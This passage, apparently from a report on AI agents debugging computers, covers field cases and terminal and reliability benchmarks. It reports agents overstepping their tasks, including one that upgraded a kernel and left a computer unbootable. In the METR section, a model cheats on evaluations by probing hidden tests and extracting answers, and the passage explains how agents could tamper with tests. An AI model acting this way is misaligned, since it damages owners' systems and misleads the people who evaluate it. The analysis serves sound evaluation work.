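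To work through the cold starts alone, an agent would also have needed a second computer, a way to switch the power, and a way to read the logs or see the screen. Schaller's network-controlled power outlet shows that the equipment is cheap. This part of the person's work is a chore that better preparation removes, so it should not count as a decisive judgment.

### Whether a harness can supply the persistence

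Defenders of agents can reply that if Torvalds's contribution was to say "keep going", a program could send the same message. With a few more lines, a harness that can reject untested code could reject any answer that amounts to giving up. The harness could also vary its response. Another Slashdot commenter, who gets what he calls excuses from Claude after a while, clears the conversation and breaks the problem into smaller pieces. A harness could clear the conversation automatically and ask the model to divide the problem.

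This reply has some force, since Torvalds's note doesn't rule out that a script could have done the pushing. But a harness cannot always distinguish a premature stop from a hopeless problem, because the model may write "this is unsolvable" in both cases. Suppose an agent gives up on 100 faults, 20 of which it could repair within ten more attempts. A harness that allows ten more attempts on every fault would make at most 1,000 attempts and get 20 repairs, or about 50 attempts per repair. If only two of the faults were solvable, because most came from failing hardware, the same rule would take about 500 attempts per repair. Someone setting the limit would need to know in advance which situation is more likely.

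Pressure to continue can also lead an agent to submit a false repair. If a harness never accepts an admission of failure, the agent can finish only by presenting something that looks like success, even when the problem has no real solution. A harness that pushes the agent to continue therefore needs a strict verifier. For the black screen, the verifier would have had to check that the driver no longer allocated memory belonging to the compression hardware, but nobody could have written that check before finding the cause.

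A harness could do better than a fixed limit by measuring whether the fault recurs on demand and whether the latest tests have ruled anything out. By that standard, it was too early to stop in Torvalds's case, whatever the AI said, because the fault had become so regular that nearly every cold start could serve as an experiment. The laptop that loses its wireless connection every few days would score much worse, because each test takes days and a week without a dropout proves little. These signs can also mislead, since a fault may recur perfectly and still lie inside a chip whose internal state can't be observed.

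People also sometimes misjudge when to stop. Schaller's decision to set his scanner aside was reasonable given what he knew, but the scanner was not hopeless. A fair test would compare an expert's decisions about when to stop with a harness's decisions on the same set of faults, some solvable and some not. None of these cases includes such a comparison, so Torvalds's story shows that his AI needed pushing, but not whether Torvalds had to be the one to do it.

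### Knowledge: an old tape drive

Persistence may be the easiest human contribution to automate. Expertise is harder, and Dmitry Brant's account of a tape drive is a better example of it. Brant recovers data from QIC-80 cartridges, a common backup format in the 1990s. The drives plug into the floppy disk drive connector and need unusual, carefully timed commands. The only open-source Linux driver for them, ftape, lost its support around 2000, so Brant had to start an old computer with a very old version of Linux whenever someone sent him a tape.

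*Using Claude Code to modernize a 25-year-old kernel driver* describes how Brant asked Claude to make the ftape driver work with a current kernel. Much of the old code called kernel functions that no longer existed. Claude replaced them, compiled the driver, read the compiler's errors and tried again until there were none. This stage needed only a few manual corrections. Claude then turned the driver into a module, which Linux can load without rebuilding the whole kernel. The module loaded but could not communicate with the drive.

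From here on, Brant did part of the loop himself. Loading a module takes administrator rights, and he did not want Claude to do that unsupervised. He loaded each version and pasted the kernel's log messages into the conversation. He also gave Claude, for comparison, a log he had saved from a successful tape read on the old system. After a few rounds, Claude found the remaining fault. Nobody had set the floppy controller's hardware address, so the module used a placeholder value and reported that no such device existed. With the address set, the module detected the drive and copied the contents of a test tape.

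The job took two evenings. Brant thinks he could have done it without Claude, but it would have taken several weeks of reading documentation for obsolete kernels. He also says it would "absolutely not be possible" without a basic knowledge of how a kernel module works internally. He had a little experience with modules and a good deal with C, the language they are written in, and he made several corrections to the code by hand.

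Brant had to paste logs into the conversation only because he had withheld administrator rights, and doing so took time but little judgment. Schlarp avoided this chore by giving Claude virtual machines that it could crash and restart. Brant's saved log mattered more. Claude learned from it how a working drive looks from the kernel's side, and the log existed because Brant had used these drives for years and kept a record. An agent with access to the old computer could have produced a similar log, but someone would have had to know that the comparison was worth making.

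Brant's claim about necessary knowledge is harder to assess, because he doesn't describe most of the manual corrections. He may be right about his own project and the model he had, but the claim fails as a general rule. Schlarp got a working driver without any experience of the Windows kernel, and without the complete source code that Brant started from. But as a security engineer, he knew how to set up a debugger and knew not to assume that a specification was correct. The two accounts suggest that knowledge of the particular system has become less important, but that knowing how to check an explanation against a machine still helps a great deal.

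### Supervision: 180,000 lines for Paint.NET

Rick Brewster, the author of Paint.NET, had far more code to supervise. Claude wrote him a 180,000-line replacement for Direct2D, while the rest of the program has about 700,000 lines and took him more than 20 years. In the account Willison quotes, Brewster praises Claude for clever and tireless reverse engineering in working out the formulas behind Direct2D's built-in image effects. He also says he had to "babysit" it and found some really bad design decisions.

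His most specific complaint is about reference counting. Direct2D belongs to a family of Windows components in which each object keeps a count of how many parts of the program are using it. A part adds one to the count when it starts using an object and subtracts one when it finishes, and the object is deleted when the count reaches zero. For a while, Claude's code left out the additions. If two parts of the program share an image and only one adds to the count, the image is deleted when that part finishes, even though the other still needs it.

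This mistake shows why supervision matters. The program may run normally for some time afterward, because the deleted object's memory often keeps its old contents until something else overwrites them. A quick look at the screen or a short automatic test could easily miss the mistake, but Brewster knew the rule and knew to look for it.

But his account also counts against a strong version of the human-centered view. Most of the code has had no thorough review, so he supplied judgment only where he happened to look or where something went wrong. His expertise was decisive for the faults he caught. The rest of the code may contain faults he has no way of knowing about yet, but where it works, Claude got it right without him.

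### Damage to the machine

A person also decides how much risk to take with a computer. In *AMD Video Drivers, LLMs, and Debian Kernels*, Russell Coker describes a workstation of his that had been crashing at least once a day. ChatGPT asked him to run several commands and concluded from the output that the graphics driver was probably at fault, but it had no solution. Coker had tried every other convenient option, so he installed an experimental kernel, and the machine then ran for more than four days. He doesn't recommend such kernels without a very good reason, and he judged that daily crashes were one. He also ran each command himself and knew its output was safe to share. He warns that a chatbot could lead a novice to run commands that expose sensitive data.

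An agent with administrator rights can make such decisions without asking. The best-known early example is from 2024. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research, had written a small harness that let Claude run shell commands. From his laptop, he asked it to connect to his desktop computer, whose network address he didn't know, and then walked away. When he came back about ten minutes later, the agent had found the computer and connected to it, which was all he had asked for. It had then looked around the system and upgraded its software, including the kernel. When the new kernel did not take effect, it edited the settings of the boot loader, the program that starts the operating system. Shlegeris was amused and let it continue, and afterwards the computer no longer started.

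Shlegeris blamed his own recklessness and said that an instruction to stop once the task was complete would have prevented the damage. The models and harnesses of 2024 are out of date, so the incident is weak evidence of how often this happens now. But the problem persists. In 2026, Axboe's agent wiped a disk, though only in a virtual machine that he could repair, and agents also took unauthorized actions outside their test environments.

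In Torvalds's debugging session, the AI tried to stop before it had found the cause, while Shlegeris's agent carried on after it had finished its task. A harness that prompts an agent to continue whenever it stops might have helped Torvalds, but it would have encouraged the wrong behavior on Shlegeris's computer. The harness would need information about what the task was, whether the agent had completed it, and which changes the owner would accept along the way. Both men gave an agent a job on a Linux computer, but only Torvalds wanted the kernel changed.

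Owners can limit the damage without watching every command. They can give the agent a virtual machine that they can restore, withhold administrator rights until a step needs them, or require approval before the agent touches the kernel, the boot loader or a disk. These precautions hinder the agent most on problems where physical access matters most, and for those the owner has to let the agent change a system that it may break. Torvalds's fault would not have occurred on a simulated graphics card, and an agent barred from changing the kernel could not have tested any of the 24 patches.

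## How often agents succeed on terminal tasks

The field cases can't show how often agents succeed, because nobody counted the failed attempts. A benchmark's builders choose the tasks in advance, run every agent on all of them, and publish the failures as well as the successes. Nobody helps the agent during a trial, so the score also indicates how well agents do without a person to tell them to keep going or to notice a flipped image.

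### What a Terminal-Bench task consists of

Terminal-Bench began in May 2025 as a project led by Stanford University and the Laude Institute, and AI companies often quote their scores on it when they release a model. Each task has an instruction, an environment, tests and a reference solution, which is a script of commands that completes the task. According to Terminal-Bench's *Tasks*, a guide for contributors, a person must write both the instruction and the reference solution, and the instruction must name any files the tests look for. The environment is usually a single container, and the tests check it only after the agent has stopped.

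The tests check only the final state, so the agent can reach it by any route. In an example from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, the agent must train a program that classifies customer reviews. The program's file must be smaller than 150 MB, and the program must be at least 62% accurate on reviews the agent has never seen. An agent gets credit for a task only if it passes every test, so it would get no credit for an accurate program with a 151 MB file.

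Reviewers also test the task itself. Justin Bauer, one of the benchmark's reviewers, describes the procedure in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026). The reference solution has to pass, and a trial in which the agent does nothing has to fail. Strong agents then attempt the task, and reviewers read the transcripts to see whether failures come from the difficulty of the work or from unclear instructions. When Bauer checked the hardest tasks in the finished set, he still found a few that couldn't be solved, because the tests didn't match the instructions or the time limit was too short.

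### A spectrum in unexpected units

The task on which an early agent accepted negative amplitudes requires investigation. The agent receives a file from a Raman spectrometer, an instrument that shines a laser at a material and measures the light that comes back. The light is stronger at certain positions, called peaks, and the agent must fit a curve to two of them. The part of the instruction that Epoch AI reproduces requires four numbers per peak, which describe its position, width, height and background level.

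Physicists normally give the position of such a peak as a wavenumber, the number of waves that fit into a centimeter. But the file gives wavelengths in nanometers, as Terminal-Bench explains. A careful agent might proceed like this:

1. It opens the file and looks at the range of positions.
2. It recalls where the peaks should be. One has the name "2D", which suggests graphene, a form of carbon whose 2D peak lies near 2,700 waves per centimeter.
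3. It looks near 2,700 in the file and finds no such peak.
4. It finds the places where the light really is strongest and considers which unit would put the known peaks there.
5. It tries wavelengths. Ten million divided by a wavelength in nanometers gives a wavenumber, so the 2D peak should appear at about 3,704 if the file lists plain wavelengths.
6. It converts the positions, repeats the fit, and checks that the heights are positive and the widths plausible.

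The second and fifth steps rely on remembered physics, while the third and fourth rely on the file. The early agent skipped the third step. It fitted curves where it expected peaks, and the fitting software returned numbers, as such software often does even where there is no peak. The agent probably knew all the physics it needed, but it didn't revise its expectation to fit the data. That trial was in spring 2025, so it is a better example of the kind of task than of what current agents can do.

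### Scores, version by version

Terminal-Bench has gone through six versions, and the scores on one don't carry over to the next. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* gives most of the release dates and the number of tasks. (Snorkel AI, a company that produces training data, helps to fund the benchmark.)

The record on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 64.9% in the benchmark's first months to 82.0% in April 2026, according to *Terminal-Bench 2* by Codesota, a site that tracks leaderboards. On version 2.1, GPT-6 Astra reached 87.4% on the public leaderboard, which Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* reproduces. Vals AI, which runs its own tests, listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.6% and GPT-6 Astra at 87.3% on 1 October 2026. OpenAI reports higher scores, which R&D World (2026) lists as 88.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 91.9% when it uses several agents at once.

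Terminal-Bench 3.0 started again with 74 new tasks, and its team reported that the best scores at launch were 34.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 33.8% for Claude Fable 5. Version 4.0, released the following month, kept 66 of those tasks. By the second half of October, Claude Opus 5.5 led the 4.0 leaderboard with 64.8%. In late November, the top three models in Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* were Kimi K3.1 Pro with 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%.

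| Version | Released | Tasks | A leading score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | 82.0%, GPT-5.5, April 2026 |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | The same 89, with 28 repaired | 87.6%, Claude Opus 5.5, October 2026 |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 new ones | 34.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol, at launch |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 of the 74, some of them repaired | 67.2%, Kimi K3.1 Pro, late November 2026 |
| 4.1 | By November 2026 | The same 66, with updated tests | 71.2%, Copilot Fusion, late November 2026 |

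The order at the top of 4.0 is uncertain. Snorkel AI lists Kimi K3.1 Pro at 60.9% on the same version, six points lower than Artificial Analysis does and behind Claude Opus 5.5. The published margins of about three points cover variation between runs but not the choice of tasks, which matters because there are only 66 tasks, each worth 1.5 points. If they were a random sample from a large pool of similar tasks, a score of 65% would estimate the score on the whole pool with a standard error of up to 6 points. The scores are good evidence that the best agents solve about two-thirds of these tasks, but not that one of the leaders is better than another.

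### Why scores from different versions don't compare

The same model, Claude Fable 5 running in Claude Code, scored 83.8% on version 2.1, 33.8% on 3.0 and 44.5% on 4.0. The score dropped on 3.0 because the builders wrote harder tasks after so many of the old ones had become easy. The rise on 4.0 reflects repairs and more generous limits, and perhaps a different setting for how long the model should reason. Comparing only the best scores on each version could therefore give the false impression that agents got much worse in July and recovered by November.

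The Terminal-Bench team says it removed eight tasks between versions 3.0 and 4.0: two because the latest models solved them every time, two because models refused to attempt them, two because solutions had appeared in public, and two because of other defects. It repaired another 19 (Snorkel AI counts 20). Removing easy tasks lowers the average score and repairing unfair ones raises it, so a 3.0 score can't be converted into a 4.0 score without running the agent again.

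Faulty tasks can distort scores. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Some tasks relied on software from the internet that had changed since the release. Others allowed too little time or memory for a valid solution to finish. In one task, the instructions called for a PostgreSQL database query but the tests were written for Spark SQL, a different dialect, so an agent that wrote a correct PostgreSQL query failed. Repairing the tasks raised scores among 19 agents by up to 12 percentage points but barely changed their ranking.

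Time limits can make an agent look less able than it is. When Buchanan and colleagues switched OpenAI models from Codex to Terminus 2, a deliberately simple agent from the benchmark's builders, accuracy on version 2.1 fell by up to 29.9 points. Allowing more time for each task closed the gap, so the models could still do the work in Terminus 2 but needed longer. Version 4.0 gives every task eight hours, and the strongest models now rarely run out of time. This is closer to leaving an agent running overnight, as Schlarp did with his driver.

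More time doesn't eliminate the differences between harnesses. GPT-5.5 has at least six scores on version 2.1:

| Who published the score | Agent software | GPT-5.5 on version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Vals AI | Codex | 57.3% |
| Vals AI | Terminus 2 | 76.4% |
| Public leaderboard | Terminus 2 | 78% |
| Anthropic | mini-SWE-agent | About 81% |
| Public leaderboard | Codex | 83.2% |
| OpenAI | OpenAI's own setup | 88.0% |

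Codex does better than Terminus 2 on the public leaderboard but much worse in Vals AI's tests, so no fixed correction would make the scores comparable. The Codex runs at Vals AI took about three and a half minutes per task, half as long as the Terminus 2 runs there. A setting that makes the model reason less could explain both the speed and the low score, but that is a guess.

The harness also affects scores on newer tests. ShellBench, a benchmark of personal errands such as handling email and bills, appeared in November 2026. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, which relays a TechCrunch report, says Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in one harness and 38.1% in another. Each agent attempted every task three times, and even the top agent, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded all three times on fewer than half of the tasks. Consistency may matter more than the average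 to someone with a broken computer, because a failed first attempt can leave the machine in a worse state for the second.

When a change to the benchmark requires agents to run again, the version number now gets a new first digit, as in 4.0. When only the tests change, it gets a new second digit, as in 4.1, and the builders can apply the new tests to stored results. Progress is therefore clearest when models are compared on the same version and in the same harness. On 4.0, in Claude Code, scores rose by almost half in about three months, from 44.5% for Claude Fable 5 in June to 53.9% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 64.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

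### Tasks from recordings of real work

A benchmark's builders choose its tasks, and a specialist who tries to defeat the latest models may produce puzzles that no administrator would ever meet. Chu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TerminalWorld*, tried to avoid this by starting from work that people had actually done. They used asciinema, a website where people share recordings of their terminal sessions as text, including every command and the computer's response. They turned the recordings into tasks in five steps:

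1. They collected 80,870 recordings and kept 9,492. They removed very short sessions, sessions that exposed private data, and any that used full-screen programs such as text editors. They also removed recordings that a container could not reproduce, for instance because they needed Windows or proprietary software.
2. A language model read each remaining recording, inferred what the person wanted to achieve, and wrote an instruction that describes only the end result. It also extracted a clean list of commands as the reference solution.
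3. An agent built a container for each task and repaired it until the reference solution ran without an error. This worked for 5,035 tasks.
4. The agent wrote tests and tried them in new containers. The tests had to accept the reference solution, reject a container in which nothing had happened, and reject a partial version of the solution. 1,530 tasks survived.
5. The team selected 200 of the harder tasks and ran each reference solution by hand, correcting the container where necessary.

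Chu and colleagues also checked a random sample of 150 of the 1,530 tasks and judged that 136 preserved the purpose of the recording. In some of the other 14, a minor step had become the goal.

They then ran eight models on the 200 checked tasks, all in Terminus 2. Claude Opus 4.7 did best with 62.5%, and the average was about 55%. On average, the models solved 87.5% of the tasks that involved setting up a software environment but only 39.3% of the debugging and testing tasks. Debugging is closest to the problems in the field cases, but only 36 of the 1,530 tasks are in that category, so the 200 checked tasks can include only a few of them. The low rate fits the idea that finding a cause is harder than carrying out a known procedure, but establishing that would take many more tasks.

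All eight models are from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher. The kinds of mistakes are more informative than the scores. In about two-thirds of the failed runs, the agent followed a reasonable plan but got an important detail wrong. One agent, for example, ran a build with a file named `Makefile-v5` when it should have requested a target named `build-v5`. In just over half, the agent never tried a specialized tool that the reference solution used. One agent that had to produce a DjVu document spent 56 rounds assembling the file's binary structure by hand, although listing the programs installed in the container would have revealed two for the job.

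#### Effort without progress

Failed runs used on average 3.3 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) as successful ones and took 1.4 times as long. They made up 43% of the attempts and 63% of the cost. GPT-5.5 used about 76,000 tokens in a successful run and more than a million in a failed one. Chu and colleagues call this an "efficiency paradox" and conclude that agents keep exploring without getting closer to a solution.

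Part of the difference arises because an agent that succeeds can stop, while one that is stuck continues until it gives up or runs out of time. Hard tasks also need more work and fail more often. Failed runs would therefore be longer even if every extra command improved the odds of success. The difference also depends on the harness. Claude Opus 4.7 took 25 turns in failed runs and 12 in successful ones when it ran in Terminus 2, but about 18 in both when it ran in Claude Code. Some agents do search without progress, as the one with the DjVu file did, but the averages don't show that exploration in general is wasteful.

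Terminal-Bench 4.0 includes a similar case. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens, the most of any model on the leaderboard, and solved 12.4% of the tasks, while GPT-6 Astra used 1.5 billion and solved 58.2%. With some models, a harness that simply makes the agent continue would therefore increase the cost long before it improved the success rate.

#### A weak correlation from eight models

Chu and colleagues also compared their results with the same models' scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The correlation was 0.20, but it would be close to 1 if the two benchmarks measured the same ability. From this, they conclude that Terminal-Bench doesn't measure much of what everyday terminal work requires.

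This conclusion is stronger than the data allow. A correlation of 0.20 among only eight models is compatible with true values from about −0.6 to 0.8. The comparison also mixes harnesses, because it uses the Terminal-Bench scores that the companies reported. GPT-5.5 scored 82.7% on Terminal-Bench in Codex with a very high reasoning setting, but 53.5% on TerminalWorld in Terminus 2 with a medium setting. The correlation is about 0.57 among the other seven models, and about 0.49 among the five models that used Terminus 2 on both benchmarks. These figures are just as uncertain, but they show that the low correlation depends heavily on one model that ran under different conditions.

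#### How much exploration is left

TerminalWorld may also be less informative about exploration than its origin in real work suggests. Its filter removed about 8% of the original recordings as aimless exploration, such as sessions in which someone repeatedly listed folders and opened files. People looking for an unknown fault often do just that, though removing these sessions is reasonable if the aim is to find tasks with a clear goal. Most of the remaining recordings were planned demonstrations whose makers already knew the commands. The language model then removed failed attempts and typing errors from the reference solution.

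The agents still had to explore a little. They received only a description of the end result and had no internet connection, so they had to find out what the container held and which tools would work. When they succeeded, their commands usually overlapped little with those in the original recording. For instance, some agents extracted a password from recorded network traffic with `tshark` and a short Python program, while the reference solution used `ettercap`. The benchmark contained nothing like Torvalds's debugging session, because the filter would probably have thrown out a recording of it.

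### Passes that are not solutions

These scores are accurate only if the tests pass correct solutions and fail incorrect ones. A defective task can reject a correct solution, as with the database query. It can also produce a false pass, where the agent passes the tests without solving the problem. The agent may have found the expected answer in a hidden file, altered the program that checks its work, or done just enough to satisfy a careless test. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Many of the tests Claude wrote for Schlarp's driver would have passed almost any driver.

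Cheating can greatly change an agent's measured performance. METR, a nonprofit research group, estimates an agent's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a person would need, that the agent completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is different from how long an agent can run. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested in the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

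METR then calculated the horizon in three ways:

- If every cheating attempt counts as a failure, which is METR's standard method, the horizon is about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.
- If METR discards the cheating attempts, the estimate is 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work.
- If they count as successes, the estimate exceeds 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

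Suppose an agent attempts ten very long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the four attempts are left out, and 70% if they count as success. The horizon depends on where the success rate crosses 50%, so how cheating is scored on a few long tasks can change it a lot.

None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure treats the agent as unable to do a task that it might have solved honestly if there had been no shortcut. Counting it as success gives the agent credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the resulting numbers as a robust measurement of what the model can do.

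METR's results show that a strong agent may look for weaknesses in the test while it explores the machine. The two can be hard to tell apart, because both involve reading files, trying commands and noticing what the system allows. Reading an unexpected file may be the best way to find a fault on an owner's computer, but in a benchmark that file may contain the answer. METR used its own tasks and harness, so its results don't show how many Terminal-Bench passes are false.

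An agent can also pass the tests and still leave damage behind. In ShellBench, about a tenth of the attempts that produced the right result broke at least one safety requirement. Terminal-Bench's tests check only the parts of the final state that their author thought of, so they might not detect that an agent had upgraded the kernel along the way, as Shlegeris's did.

### Moving the tests out of the agent's reach

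In the original format, the harness copied the tests into the agent's container after the agent had stopped, and ran them there. Because the agent had controlled that container, it could have replaced a program that the tests needed with one that always reports success. Task authors also sometimes copied the tests into the container's starting image by mistake, so the agent could read them. Harbor, the software that now runs the benchmark, has a task format designed to prevent this mistake, which its *Differences from Terminal-Bench* describes.

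Since version 3.0, the tests run in a separate container that the agent has never touched. When the agent stops, the harness saves the files that the task asked for, such as a compiled program, a copy of a database or the disk image of a virtual machine, and loads them into this second container. Altered programs left in the first container therefore don't affect the tests. The builders can also use the saved files to regrade old results after correcting a test, which is how 4.1 can use new tests on the same tasks.

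This is only a partial remedy because it doesn't fix a careless test. If the expected answer is somewhere in the agent's container, the agent can copy it into the file it submits, and the second container will accept it. If the test runs a compiled program that the agent submitted, that program can also act inside the second container. GPT-5.6 Sol used its submissions in much this way when it probed METR's hidden tests.

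Terminal-Bench therefore takes other precautions against cheating. Before a task is added, reviewers tell agents to try to cheat on it, and they rewrite the tests if one succeeds. In version 3.0, agents can use the internet but are told not to search for solutions to the specific task. The team reports that this works surprisingly well, but it had to remove two tasks from version 4.0 because their solutions had become public.

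Moving the tests to another container works less well for problems on live systems, because files can be copied there but a running program normally can't. To check whether a service recovers or a device responds, a test has to examine the machine the agent worked on, or a restarted copy of it that may behave differently.

### From unfamiliar problems to unsolved ones

By late 2026, the best agents solved about two-thirds of the tasks in a set that specialists had designed to be difficult, with up to eight hours for each task and no human help. Even allowing for some false passes, this is good evidence that agents can make progress on unfamiliar problems without a person. But the rate doesn't apply to an administrator's own problems. The builders remove tasks that all the latest models can solve, which lowers the score, and they provide a clearly stated goal and a container with everything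 needed, which raises it.

Some tasks closely resemble the undocumented problems in the field cases. In some version 3.0 tasks, the agent must work out a specification by reverse engineering and submit it, as Claude did with the driver for the Surface table. But whoever wrote the task knows the answer and has confirmed that the supplied material is enough to find it, while the owner of an old scanner doesn't know whether the available material is enough.

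Every Terminal-Bench task needs a reference solution, so the benchmark excludes unsolved problems and giving up is always wrong. At the benchmark's launch, an agent assigned to build a Linux kernel got stuck in a text editor it had installed and gave up, which was fairly counted as a failure. On a real computer, the correct answer may be that a problem can't be repaired without new hardware, and an agent that recognizes this after an hour is more useful than one that searches for eight. A benchmark with only solvable tasks can't measure that judgment, which seems to be much of what people contribute in the field.

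Axboe's slow disk was an unsolved problem that could now be made into a task. Someone could put the old QEMU source code in a container, tell the agent that reads from one type of disk are slow, and accept any repair that makes them about as fast as reads from the other types. That would be a good task, but its author would have to supply the facts that made the original problem tractable, namely that the delay is a fault rather than a property of the disk, that it lies in QEMU rather than in the kernel, and that a particular test reproduces it every time. Benchmarks that deliberately break a running service give the agent less of this help, because it has to discover which part has failed, but their authors still know what they broke.

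## Finding faults in kernels and running services

To find a fault, an agent starts with a symptom and works back to the cause. Suppose a shop's payment program takes more memory with every sale and never releases it, so the program runs out of memory and crashes every few hours. *Detection* means noticing that payments are failing and that the alarms around the system have a common source. *Diagnosis* means finding the code that should release the memory but doesn't. A *repair* corrects that code, whereas restarting the program restores payments for only a few hours.

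A verifier that checks only whether payments work would accept a restart that restores them without removing the cause of the failure. A high repair rate is therefore good evidence of successful exploration only if the agent also had to name the cause, or if the verifier checks that the cause is gone.

### Records, source code and running systems

Some benchmarks limit what an agent can find out by supplying only logs and measurements saved from a failed system. In the shop example, the agent could see that memory use rose before each crash and that the rises began after Tuesday's update. It could rule out explanations that don't fit the times, but it couldn't undo the update to see whether the rises stop. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) object that such tests leave out the essential skill of probing a system and watching how it responds.

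Other benchmarks provide a bug report and the source code. The agent can trace the failed payment through the code to the missing instruction and explain how the memory runs out. But a large program may contain several mistakes that could cause the same symptom, and reading the code may not show which one did.

With a running system, the agent can return to the version from before Tuesday and measure memory use again. This tests the suspected cause directly, but the older version may break something else, and restarting wipes memory the agent might have needed to examine.

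### One fault at a time

Clark and colleagues built their benchmark, SREGym, on running systems. Its 90 problems come from site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services available. Each problem uses a demonstration application, such as a hotel booking site, that runs on Kubernetes. Kubernetes is software that starts, connects and restarts the many small programs in a large service. The benchmark introduces a fault, such as a wrong network port, while simulated customers use the application. The agent can read logs and measurements and run Kubernetes commands. It submits a written diagnosis and then tries to restore the service. A language model grades the diagnosis with a nine-question checklist, and a program tests whether the fault is gone and the service has recovered.

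Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, diagnosed the fault correctly in 72.6% of runs and repaired it in 75.6%, but it did both in only 60.7%. About a fifth of its successful repairs followed a wrong diagnosis. Clark and colleagues give two explanations. Sometimes an agent recognized a symptom and applied a standard remedy without understanding the cause, which fits the view that agents mostly recall known fixes. In other runs, the agent saw that its first repair had failed and formed a new hypothesis, so feedback from the running system did help. Stratus, a specialized agent, made 3.8 repair attempts on average after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a right one, which suggests that the second explanation covers many of the cases. Depending on the agent, between 11% and 32% of correct diagnoses led to no successful repair.

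Clark and colleagues repeated the runs with brief, harmless disturbances elsewhere in the system. Every agent diagnosed the fault correctly less often, and Claude Code's rate of correct diagnoses fell to 62.6%. Agents tended to pursue the first thing that looked abnormal. In several cases they dismissed evidence of the real cause because it was unrelated to the disturbance they were investigating.

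The agents also did much worse on unusual faults. Claude Code got both the diagnosis and the repair right in 60.8% of runs on 34 problems from two earlier benchmarks, AIOpsLab and ITBench, but in 28.2% of runs on 13 problems with new kinds of fault. In one of the new problems, the computer sometimes fails to read from its disk. Claude Code and Stratus blamed the application's code in all their runs and never checked the kernel's messages or the disk's health report. The benchmark imitates this fault by making read requests fail, so it is unclear whether either source would have shown anything. In another problem, programs keep retrying requests that have timed out, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the original surge has passed. Agents found either the aggressive retry setting or the shortage of resources, but no agent connected the two.

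AIOpsLab and ITBench had also put agents on live systems, but Clark and colleagues think agents can too easily pass the problems in both benchmarks without making a real repair. The program that causes the fault runs where the agent can find it and switch it off. A script that keeps restarting programs could pass 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems. This criticism deserves some caution because it comes from the makers of a rival benchmark, SREGym, though several of them had helped to build ITBench.

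### Sixty faults in an hour

An agent in SREGym knows that something has gone wrong and can concentrate on it. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) removes both advantages. It puts agents in charge of a running application for about 90 minutes and introduces around 60 faults during the first hour, at an increasing rate. On average, about six faults are active at a time, and at most eleven. Nobody tells the agent when a fault begins. Every two minutes, it receives a list of all the alarms so far and has up to 110 seconds to act. It can keep notes for its next turn.

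The faults come from a catalog of 700 for three demonstration applications, made up of 11, 20 and 41 small programs. Some are direct interference, such as a cut network connection. Others come in software updates, because mistakes in code and configuration cause many real incidents. They caused about 40% of the serious incidents in a study of a large cloud service that Tian and colleagues cite. One update adds a price check that reads only the whole-number part of a price and so rejects anything that costs less than a dollar. The faulty code passes the program's ordinary tests, so the agent can notice the mistake only from its effects. It can then return to the previous version, or correct the code and release it through the same process that delivered the fault. The benchmark removes each fault after four to twelve minutes.

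The benchmark records every alarm, measurement and action, and a program computes the scores afterwards. No language model acts as a judge, so anyone with the recording can repeat the calculation. For each fault, *a* is 1 if the agent linked at least one of its alarms to a reported incident, *b* is 1 if it named the faulty program and the responsible file or setting, and *c* is 1 if it repaired the fault in time. Otherwise they are 0. The fault then earns

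(*a* + *ab* + *abc*) / 3

A repair therefore earns nothing unless the agent has also reported the incident and its cause. The final score is the average over all faults, multiplied by 100. The benchmark halves this score if the agent attempts a forbidden action, but no agent did. The scores may understate the agents' ability, because a diagnosis that describes the right cause in words the benchmark doesn't list counts as wrong.

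Tian and colleagues tested ten methods. One was a script, and the other nine ran with each of two inexpensive models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The table shows six of the 19 results.

| Method | Model | Alarms linked | Cause located | Repaired | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent | Kimi K2.5 | 77.5% | 49.1% | 1.7% | 41.3 |
| Runbook | None | 65.8% | 36.4% | 2.4% | 33.5 |
| Keep-agent | GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.6% | 31.3% | 1.7% | 31.3 |
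| ReAct | Kimi K2.5 | 69.4% | 7.9% | 0.6% | 25.4 |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.2% | 13.8% | 2.3% | 20.4 |
| Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 14.3 |

The script, Runbook, looks up each alarm in a fixed table and takes the listed action, such as returning to the previous version when errors increase. Only Keep-agent beat it. Keep-agent also uses fixed rules to group the alarms, then calls the model once per turn to diagnose and plan repairs. The agents that chose their own commands did worse. Only Keep-agent took any fault through all three stages. It did so for one of 57 faults with Kimi K2.5 and two of 59 with GPT-5.6 Luna.

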